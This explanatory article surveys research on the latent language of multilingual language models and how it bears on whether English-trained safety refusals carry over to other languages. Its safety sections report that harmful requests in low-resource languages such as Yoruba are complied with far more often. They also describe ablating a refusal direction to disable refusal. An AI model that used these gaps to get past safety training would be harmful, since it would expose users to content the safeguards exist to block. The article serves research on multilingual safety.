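# Latent language, language similarity and the transfer of safety behaviour in multilingual language models

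## What do latent language and cross-lingual transfer mean?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Most such models learn mainly from English text, yet they answer questions in German, Chinese or Swahili. Some researchers have tried to explain this by examining the network's latent language, which is the language whose words its intermediate states most resemble while it processes text, whatever the language of the prompt. In models trained mostly on English, this often appears to be English. Other researchers study the model's behaviour, focusing on cross-lingual transfer, which is an improvement or change of behaviour in one language that results from training in another.

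Both ideas matter for AI safety. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and they do most of this training in English. In tests, whether a refusal learned in English works in another language depends a good deal on the language, although one might expect it to work in all of them if the model handles every language through internal states close to English.

### From tokens to word probabilities

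A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token has its own entry in a learned table, and the entry is a vector, that is, a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. As Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, set out, each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector it receives. For the token at position *i* and the layer *j*:

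$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here *h* is the activation vector, the model's internal state at that position, and *f* is the layer's computation, which uses the vectors at position *i* and all earlier positions. By the middle layers, the vector at the last word of a question therefore carries information from the whole question.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This step, the unembedding, gives every token a score *z*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

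$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The model chooses a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole procedure again for the next one.

Training tunes the layers so that the last vector predicts the next token well, but it doesn't directly constrain which language, if any, the intermediate vectors resemble. Since all these vectors have the same length, a researcher can apply the unembedding to a middle layer's vector and see which words it favours. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 a list of French words with Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank. The last layer ranked the Chinese word for flower first, while intermediate layers favoured the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

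### How unequal the training data are

Llama 2 is the usual example, partly because its developers published figures that most others do not. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a language-identification tool labelled 89.70% of the training corpus as English. The tool could not assign a language to another 8.38%, some of which was program code. German made up 0.17%, French 0.16% and Swedish 0.15%. Chinese, Spanish and Russian made up 0.13% each, so the corpus contained roughly 690 times as much English as Chinese. The published table lists only languages that made up at least 0.005% of the corpus, and it does not include Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers.

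Even a small share of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens is a lot of text. Chinese, at 0.13%, comes to about 2.6 billion tokens, and Wendler and colleagues use the same arithmetic to put German at 3.4 billion. These figures are rough because Meta's shares count documents, while the calculation treats them as shares of tokens. A language at the table's cut-off would have about 100 million tokens, and Yoruba has fewer. The Chinese figure matters for the argument about latent language because a model trained on billions of Chinese tokens could plausibly have learned to process Chinese directly, so one cannot assume that it must go through English.

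Newer models also lean towards English, though the evidence is indirect. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) each generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt, then counted how often each language appeared. This method assumes that what a model writes unprompted reflects its training data. All the models they compared produced a much higher share of English than Common Crawl contains, the public web archive from which developers draw much of their training text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up 42.08% of one 2025 Common Crawl release, followed by Russian at 6.48%.

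Takase and Honda checked their method against Meta's published figures and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of Llama 2. These correlations support the method's ranking of languages more than the exact shares. The imbalance between languages coincides with differences in ability. On the same set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 87.2% in English, 72.8% in Russian and 56.8% in Swahili.

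### Script, family and resource level

Three properties of a language come up often in this research and are easy to confuse. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Ge'ez. A language family is a group of languages with a common ancestor. English and Russian both belong to the Indo-European family, and Yoruba belongs to the Niger-Congo family. Resource level is the amount of text and tooling available for training models in a language, which is large for a high-resource language and small for a low-resource one.

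Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data each has, a scale that many later studies use. They measured raw text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task) by counting entries in two large dataset catalogues. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 holds 2,191, or 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers between them.

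Joshi and colleagues put English in class 5 and Russian in class 4. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, lists Yoruba in class 2 and Tajik, a close relative of Persian, in class 1. Together the four languages cover every combination of two scripts and two resource levels:

| Language | Family | Script | Resource class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
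| English | Indo-European | Latin | 5 | high |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Latin | 2 | low |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 4 | high |
| Tajik | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 1 | low |

Yoruba shares most of its letters with English and has some 47 million speakers, but developers have little Yoruba data. Russian uses a different alphabet from English, yet it is the largest language in FineWeb-2, a web corpus of languages other than English. It accounts for 605 million documents, or 13.26% of the total, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model.

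Resource level describes how much data exists for a language, which can differ from how much a particular developer used. Russian, for example, made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's corpus. Researchers also differ on which languages count as low-resource. Ivanova lists Polish in class 4, alongside Russian, while Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) treat Polish as low-resource in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. Their grouping makes sense within a study of European languages, but a finding about "low-resource languages" based on Polish or Czech may be weak evidence about Tajik.

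### Safety training, refusal and how to count it

After its first round of training, a model continues text, whether harmful or not. Safety training comes next. For Llama 2, annotators first wrote prompts they thought might draw out unsafe replies, along with safe replies to them, and Meta trained the model to imitate those replies. Annotators then compared several of the model's own replies and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and trained the chat model to produce replies with high scores. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Finally, Meta placed an instruction to be safe and responsible before difficult prompts, collected the better replies that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

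The Llama 2 report shows how two versions of the model responded to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. The later version declined, which is called a refusal, and explained that such emails are unethical and potentially illegal.

English dominates this stage too. More than 350 people searched Llama 2 for unsafe behaviour before its release. They tried prompts in other languages, but they targeted English outputs. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably to other languages.

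A model can sometimes reply safely by giving partial help instead of refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety policy allows. The reward for a reply is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is. If a request has both innocent and dangerous uses, the model may give a general answer without the operational detail. If the model cannot safely fulfil even part of a request, OpenAI still wants it to refuse, preferably with an explanation and an alternative. Refusal remains a workable measure in multilingual safety studies because they mostly use openly harmful requests.

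The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse or answers unsafely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured it in 14 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They machine-translated 572 harmful English prompts into each language, translated the replies back into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge whether the model had refused. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 3.8% in Russian and 82.9% in Yoruba. Google's Gemma-2-9B complied less often overall but showed the same pattern, with rates of 0.4%, 2.6% and 56.6%.

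The compliance rate was close to the English rate for the language in an unfamiliar script but not for the one in Latin script. Resource level alone does not explain these results, because the same Llama model complied with 25.0% of the prompts in Japanese, which Joshi and colleagues place in their best-resourced class. The models tested were all small open-weight models from 2024, and the rates may well differ in today's largest systems.

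Studies also differ in what they count. Ivanova counts every reply that is not a refusal as compliance. The "attack success rate" of Krasnodębska and colleagues is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful response. A reply can comply without being harmful. When Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 24%, but the attack success rate was 16%.

### What would count as transfer

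In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model in a source language and test the effect in a target language. Krasnodębska and colleagues, for example, trained Llama models on 2,889 harmful English requests, each paired with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one, and then tested the models in 12 languages. English is the source language here, and Polish is one of the target languages.

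Evidence of transfer requires comparing a model's behaviour in the target language before and after safety training in the source language alone. A low compliance rate in the target language is not enough, because the developer may have included that language in the original safety training. The rates that Wang and colleagues report for Russian and Yoruba describe finished models, so they do not show where the behaviour came from. To allow a before-and-after comparison, Krasnodębska and colleagues started from copies of Llama in which other developers had disabled much of the refusal behaviour. Before the new training, the smaller copy gave harmful replies to 79% of the Polish requests, which left plenty of room for improvement. A weakness of this design is that a model that once refused in Polish may relearn this behaviour more easily than another model would learn it.

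One question is whether a shared internal representation can carry refusal from English to other languages. Wang and colleagues removed a single direction, computed from English prompts, from a model's activations and disabled refusal in the other languages as well, which suggests that it can. In contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports correlational evidence that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns that represent safety in English.

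The other question is whether the languages researchers usually test could reveal the answer. Joshi and colleagues warned in 2020 that people often train and test systems on related languages from the same part of the world. Krasnodębska and colleagues covered 12 languages, all of them European, Indo-European and written in Latin script. Wang and colleagues covered 14 languages in seven scripts, but Ivanova points out that only Yoruba is unambiguously low-resource. If refusal spread from English only to languages with similar words and the same alphabet, a test in German, Spanish and Portuguese could give much the same result as if refusal spread to every language.

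## Do multilingual models pass through English?

When a model handles a language poorly, users can translate their question into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. This works well, and some people came to assume that models do something similar internally. Wendler and colleagues quote a claim from a 2023 article by the Estonian outlet ERR News that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. They tested this idea on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, and many later studies of latent language build on their method.

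### The logit lens

Their main tool was the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. "Logit" is another name for a token's score *z*. To use the lens, a researcher runs a prompt through the model, records the activation vector at the prompt's last token after each layer, and applies the unembedding matrix *U* and softmax to every one of these vectors instead of only the last. For a prompt of *n* tokens, layer *j* then gives token *t* the probability

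$$P\left(x_{n+1}=t \mid h_n^{(j)}\right)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad z = U h_n^{(j)}$$

At the last layer, this is the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers, so one prompt yields 80 predictions. Studies differ in the details. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) normalises the vector, for example, whereas *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) does not.

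The lens can give misleading readings before the last layer, because training fits only the last layer's vectors to the unembedding. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that the readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers. If the lens shows only noise at layer 5, the vector there may still hold a lot of information in a form the unembedding doesn't pick up.

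A later method, the tuned lens, tries to correct this mismatch. For each layer, it trains a linear map plus a constant to adjust the vector so that its prediction matches the final one as closely as possible. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because this training would remove the English signal they were looking for. If a middle layer favours "flower" and the model goes on to write the Chinese word, the tuned lens would learn to turn the first into the second. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) later compared the two lenses in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, and their results are consistent with this concern. The tuned lens gave more probability to the languages of the task and less to English than the plain logit lens did.

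### Prompts with one right answer

The lens gives probabilities for tokens, and a token doesn't always belong to one language. The token "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts whose next word is obvious and clearly belongs to one language. The "fleur" prompt, on which the middle layers favoured "flower", starts with four French words and their Chinese translations, including "neige" (snow) with "雪" and "montagne" (mountain) with "山". It ends with "fleur", the Chinese word for the Chinese language and an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be "花".

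This prompt is an example of the translation task, the first of three. In the repetition task, the model has to copy a word, again after four examples. In the cloze task, the prompt gives two solved examples, and the model then fills in the word missing from a new sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and people give as a gift. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

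The researchers searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139. They translated these into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart. For example, they dropped French "photographier" because it shares the token "photo" with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

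Chinese is the only language in which all the words are single tokens. In German 45 of the words are, in French 31 and in Russian 15. For longer words, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word, so "f", "fl" and "flow" all count towards "flower". At each layer, they then compared the probability of the right word in the target language with that of its English counterpart. The two don't add up to 1, because other tokens take up the rest.

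### Llama 2, layer by layer

The translation and cloze tasks showed the same pattern in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, was about 14 bits. A completely even spread over 32,000 tokens would give about 15, so the lens's output was close to a random guess. Around the middle layer, the probability of the English word rose sharply and the entropy dropped. The English word's probability then declined while the Chinese word's grew slowly, before rising steeply in the last five layers. In German, French and Russian, the English word also rose first and the target-language word last.

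The repetition task is a harder test of the idea, because copying a word doesn't seem to require knowing what it means. Even so, when Llama 2 copied German, French or Russian words, the probability of the English word rose first, though the effect was weaker than in the other tasks. But when it copied Chinese words, the Chinese word's probability rose at least as fast as the English word's.

Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation explains the exception, since the detour through English seemed smaller where a language had single tokens for its words. Their additional test on Estonian doesn't fit this explanation well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words they used is a single token for Llama 2, yet when the 7-billion-parameter model copied Estonian words, Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers. When it translated into Estonian, English came first, as in the other languages.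 The Estonian cloze task provides little evidence for or against the explanation, because the model gave the right word a final probability of 0%.

### Three phases

The logit lens gives only a partial view of an activation vector, so Wendler and colleagues also studied the vectors as points in space, for translation into Chinese in the largest model. A token's score is the dot product of the activation vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix, so any part of the vector at right angles to the row adds nothing to the score. That part may still carry information that later layers use, such as the context or the output language.

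To measure how much of a vector bears on the choice of the next word, the researchers defined its token energy. They took the squared cosine of the angle between the vector *h* and each token's row *u*, averaged it over all *v* tokens, and divided the result by the same average for pairs of token rows:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_s\sum_t \cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

A value of 1, or 100%, would mean that the vector lies as close to the token rows as they typically lie to each other. The measured values were far lower. Together with the entropy and the word probabilities, they divide the 80 layers into three phases:

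| Phase | Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 2 | 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 3 | 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues propose that in the first phase the model joins tokens into words and words into larger units, and is not yet predicting the next word. In the second, the vector represents a concept, such as the idea of a flower. Words for this concept in any language lie fairly close to the vector, and the English word lies closest because so much of the training data was English. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards information it no longer needs, which would explain the jump in token energy.

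They doubt that Llama 2 simply translates into English, mainly because token energy is low in the second phase. If the middle layers held the English word itself, the vector should lie closer to the token rows, as it does at the end when the model is about to write the Chinese word. They conclude that the model works in a concept space biased towards English. Their measurements fit this account but don't prove it. Testing it requires experiments that alter the internal states rather than only read them, and the next section describes such experiments.

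### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

If English appears in the middle layers because the training data are mostly English, models trained on other mixtures of languages should show a different pattern. Wendler and colleagues repeated their Chinese tests on Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer, and found the same pattern as in Llama 2. They did not test a model trained mainly on a language other than English.

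Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, did so for Japanese. They compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same size, 13 billion parameters. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The test set contained 166 words and phrases in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many of them take several tokens, so the researchers fed in the correct tokens one by one, read off the probability of each at a given layer, and multiplied the probabilities.

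On Japanese prompts, Llama 2 again passed through English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, Japanese dominated, and English was almost absent on the repetition and cloze tasks.

The researchers then tested French and Chinese, which made up little of either Japanese model's training data. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when it produced Chinese and English when it produced French. This suggests that a model with two strong languages uses the one closer to the target. Swallow fit this pattern less well, because in translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was stronger when the target was French.

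The group extended this work to four languages the following year. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, paired a model that developers had adapted from an English-centric one with a model trained on a mixture from scratch, for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. Most of the adapted models still leaned mainly on English in their middle layers, with some activity in the new language. The models trained on a mixture from scratch mostly used their second language from the early layers on. The table gives some of the training mixtures and what the lens showed:

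| Model | Training data | Tested in | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese, 10% English | Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese | Japanese | mainly Japanese |
| Claire-Mistral | Mistral, then 100% French | French | little French |
| Lucie | 33.3% English, 32.1% French | French | French and English |
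| Jais | 59.0% English, 29.4% Arabic | Arabic | mainly Arabic |

The latent language depends on the training mixture, but the percentages alone don't predict it. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, yet its latent language for Arabic prompts was mainly Arabic. Claire-Mistral's further training was entirely in French, but its middle layers gave French little probability. What a model learned first seems to have a lasting effect, and a language can apparently become a latent language without making up most of the data.

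The French results are the least certain, because some of the English answers are also French words, which could make English look stronger than it was. The Arabic results are also weaker, because GPT-4 translated the test words and the researchers could not check the translations by hand. The models also differ in vocabulary and amount of training text, so the mixture may not account for all the differences between them.

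In the translation tests on models trained from scratch on a mixture of languages, the earlier middle layers favoured whichever strong language was closer to the input, and the later ones favoured whichever was closer to the output. If LLM-jp-3 translates from French into Chinese, for example, the probability of English should rise first, then that of Japanese, and finally that of Chinese. The 2025 study calls this a "Probabilistic Cascade".

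Both studies also included questions whose answer depends on the country. In the earlier one, Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year starts. Its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start, and only the last layers reached the correct "four", for April. In the later study, the models were asked, also in Japanese, for the official language of "our country". "Japanese" appeared as a candidate in Llama 2's intermediate layers, but the model answered "English", whereas Swallow and LLM-jp-3 both settled on "Japanese" in much earlier layers. The later study had only 49 such questions, and a language doesn't always identify a country, but the results suggest that an English bias in the middle layers can carry over into the content of an answer.

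### More multilingual models

Models designed from the start for many languages show less English, though it rarely disappears. Trinley and colleagues tested Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which covers 23 languages, on word translation tasks in 13 languages. They compared it with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training tokens were only about 8% multilingual, and with a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese.

In translation from English into Chinese, English dominated in Llama 3.1 until the last layers. In Aya-23, several languages became active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language, but English remained the strongest. In the adapted Llama 2, Chinese dominated most layers. Because these prompts contain English words, they cannot clearly show whether a model brings in English by itself.

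Bayazit and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving English out of the translation prompts and counting it only as a possible latent language. They used more than 16,000 prompts in nine languages. Llama-2-7B kept relatively high probability on the English words. The signal was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, where the target language also became dominant earlier. The models with weaker English signals scored higher on a set of exam-style questions testing general multilingual ability, with 27.7% for Llama-2-7B, 40.1% for Aya-23-8B and 53.1% for Apertus-8B.

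The researchers also followed two models through training, from about 210 billion tokens to 4 trillion. In Apertus, the late layers changed abruptly between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through, and after that they usually pointed clearly to one language. In OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, the lens indicated a language other than the prompt's with high confidence for a moderate share of prompts, and that share grew slowly during training. Instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, had little effect by comparison, although its data are often less multilingual. If this holds more widely, the latent language is largely in place before developers begin safety training.

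Whether a model passes through English may also depend on its size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. At regular intervals through the layers, they compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. The smallest models switched to English in the middle layers and back to the question's language at the end. In the largest Gemma (27 billion parameters), answers in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 on, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar trend.

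Llama 2 showed no such effect, since its 70-billion-parameter version favoured English just as the smaller ones did. The tasks may explain part of the difference. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the possible answers in the original language, which makes the task more like copying. Copying also weakened the English signal in Llama 2. But a difference in tasks can't explain why large and small Gemma models differed on the same questions.

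Models may also default to languages other than English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked the probability of whole scripts on prompts that lead from English into another language. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, the share of Latin-script tokens stayed near 50% up to layer 15 and reached 94% by layer 19. Common English words such as articles and prepositions peaked at 47% in layer 22 and then fell to 3%. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, then jumped to 38% in the next layer and 97% by layer 33. The study concludes that the model first favours English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script and only later shifts to the target language. Here too, the prompts contain English, which may strengthen the effect.

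There is still little evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' internal predictions develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match the English pattern. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared three reasoning models and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the study could only separate English from non-English tokens. A model that appears not to use English on a Japanese prompt may therefore be using Chinese.

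All these experiments require access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can't repeat them on closed commercial systems. The models in the comparison by Bayazit and colleagues were also small, with at most about 12 billion parameters.

The amount of English a study finds depends on its measurement method as well as the model. Besides the two lenses, Bayazit and colleagues used a probe that does not use the model's vocabulary. For each layer, they recorded the vectors that texts in each language typically produce and checked which language's vectors a new vector most resembled. This probe found less English than the logit lens in the same layers, and the gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, the logit lens still showed a large share of English, while the vectors were already closer to those of the prompt's language.

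## Is the latent language English or a shared space of meanings?

When Llama 2 translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers favour the English word "flower". At least three explanations fit this result. The model may translate "fleur" into English, work with the English word and then translate that into Chinese. It may instead work in the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed, where the English word lies nearest to the meaning. Or it may favour Latin script rather than English specifically, forming words in Latin letters first and converting them to another script later.

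The three readings make different predictions:

| Reading | What the middle layers hold | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | English words or sentences | Articles and prepositions appear in English along with nouns and verbs, and interventions built from English work best |
| Concept space nearer to English | Meanings | Sentences with the same meaning produce similar states even in a model with no dominant language, and interventions built from other languages also work |
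| Lean towards Latin script | Word forms in Latin letters | Latin letters appear even when the model has no use for an English word, and the model falls back on them when something disturbs its choice of script |

The second and third readings are compatible, since a model could process meanings in its middle layers and still be biased towards Latin letters when it starts to select tokens.

The logit lens can't show whether the latent language is English or a shared space of meanings, because it has to express every internal state as a token, even if the state holds only a meaning. English is also written in Latin script, so when the prompt is in Chinese, a bias towards English is hard to distinguish from a bias towards the script. The lens also reads states without changing them, so it may pick up information that later layers don't use. *The Latin Substrate* therefore treats its lens readings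 as a sign of what can be decoded from a state, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

One result from the Llama 2 experiments suggests that script is not the whole explanation. When the model wrote German or French, the probability of the English word still rose first, although all three languages use the Latin alphabet.

### Similar states for the same meaning

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) generalised the concept-space reading in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They took the name from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. They hypothesised that a language model likewise maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby internal states, whatever form the inputs take. If one language dominates the training data, words of that language should lie closest to these states.

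To test the first part, they took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured how closely the model's internal states for each sentence and its translation pointed in the same direction. Unrelated sentences can also score high, so they subtracted the average score of mismatched pairs. Translations still scored above this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

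The same was true of BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. The researchers applied the logit lens to BLOOM's middle layers and found no dominant language. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. A model can apparently give translations similar internal states without using English words as an intermediate step, as the concept-space view predicts.

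They also tested Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese and only its last layers were closer to English. So a lean towards Latin letters can't be a general property of language models, although models trained mostly on English may still have it.

The hub seems to extend beyond human languages. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the states at the commas of a Python list were closer to the English word "and" than to the code that came next. The states for sums in digits and sums in words were more alike when the sums had the same value, as with "5+3" and "two plus six", which share no numbers.

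*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found more direct evidence against word-for-word translation by looking at longer texts. The researchers had four models write 720 sentences each and used GPT-4o to judge whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, GPT-4o found an equivalent for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27B, 69% from Mixtral-8x22B, 55% from Llama-3.1-70B and 41% from Aya-23-35B.

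The words that first appeared in English were often nouns and verbs. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions rarely appeared in English first, in either Llama or Aya. For example, when Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) first appeared in English, but "du" and "le" did not. If these models wrote an English sentence and then translated it, articles, prepositions and conjunctions should appear in English too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because such words often have no exact English equivalent and the judge may have missed some matches.

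### Moving internal states between prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the concept space by changing internal states directly. Their method, activation patching, runs a model on a source prompt and a target prompt, copies an activation vector from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. For layer *j* and positions *i* and *i′*:

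$$h_i^{(j)}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(\text{source})$$

If the output changes, the copied vector must have carried the information behind the change.

In one experiment, the source prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian. The target prompt asked for a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The researchers copied the vector at the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable output depended on the layer:

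| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable output | Information it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) | none that affected the answer |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | the output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | the output language and the concept |

Llama 2 seems to determine the language of its answer a few layers before it determines which concept to express. Between those layers, a researcher can change the language without changing the concept. Dumas and colleagues discuss a parallel study of factual questions that found the reverse, so the order may depend on the task.

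This result still fits two accounts. The model might represent a concept and its language independently, so that one can write the state for the concept *C* in language ℓ as a sum of two separate parts:

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

Alternatively, the model might have no general concept of a lemon, only a French one and a Chinese one, with a separate mapping from each language to every other.

To choose between these accounts, the researchers averaged the model's states for the same concept across languages. They gave the model several source prompts that each contained the word for "book" in a different combination of languages, recorded the states at the end of that word, and put their average in place of the states for "lemon" in the target prompt. Llama 2 7B translated the concept correctly, and did so better than without the averaged states. If every concept were tied to its language,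 the model couldn't have used the average well.

The intervention worked when it started at any layer up to 15. When it started later, the model answered with the Chinese word for lemon, presumably because the meaning had already reached the end of the prompt. Averaging may help because languages differ in which words are ambiguous. For example, the English "bank" can mean the side of a river, but the French "banque" can't.

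Dumas and colleagues found the same pattern in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 2B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B. They also inserted averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model could describe the concept. The states therefore carry more meaning than the model needs to pick a single translation.

This is good evidence against a separate set of concepts for each language, but weaker evidence against translation into English. If Llama 2 turned every foreign word for "book" into the English word by the middle layers, the states would already be much alike, and averaging them would do little harm. Evidence on whether states from English have an advantage over states from other languages would help to distinguish translation into English from a shared space of meanings.

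### Steering with English and with other languages

Steering experiments offer such evidence. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. A simple way to build one is to record the model's states for two opposite inputs and take the difference, for example between "love" and "hate":

$$v_l = h_l(\text{love}) - h_l(\text{hate}), \qquad h_l(x) \leftarrow h_l(x) + \gamma v_l$$

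Here *l* is the layer and *γ* sets how strongly the vector acts. Adding *v* should make the model more likely to write about love. If all languages share one concept space equally, a vector from English, Dutch or Mandarin should work about equally well on the same text.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* tested this with 72 target words in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word in each language, the researchers built steering vectors from ten sentences containing the word, and used ten open prompts that the word could plausibly continue. "She took a", for instance, could lead to "bus" or "walk". A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. Steering counted as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't break down into stuttering or nonsense. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language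 the model was writing in.

Wu and colleagues got a different result when they steered the tone of a text. They had Llama 3 continue 1,000 text openings in Spanish and 1,000 in Chinese. The steering vectors came from a single pair of words, such as "Good" and "Bad" in English or "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish. Vectors from English words were about as effective as vectors from the text's own language, and the continuations usually stayed fluent and relevant.

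English words worked better in some of their Llama 2 tests. Without steering, the model's Spanish continuations had an average sentiment score of 0.144. Steering them to be more negative with Spanish words left the score at 0.143, while English words lowered it to 0.097. In one Chinese test, steering with Chinese words also raised the average perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, to 546, compared with 14 for English words. That average varied so much between runs that a few failures probably account for most of it.

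The remaining difference may have several causes. The studies had different goals, and a test that requires a particular word will be more sensitive to a bias in word choice than a test of overall tone, which a model can express in many ways. The choice of layer may also matter, because Wu and colleagues always intervened at layer 17, whereas *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* tried several layers and reported results for the best ones. That paper also cites model size and the difference between long texts and tasks with a single right word as reasons why studies disagree about the latent language.

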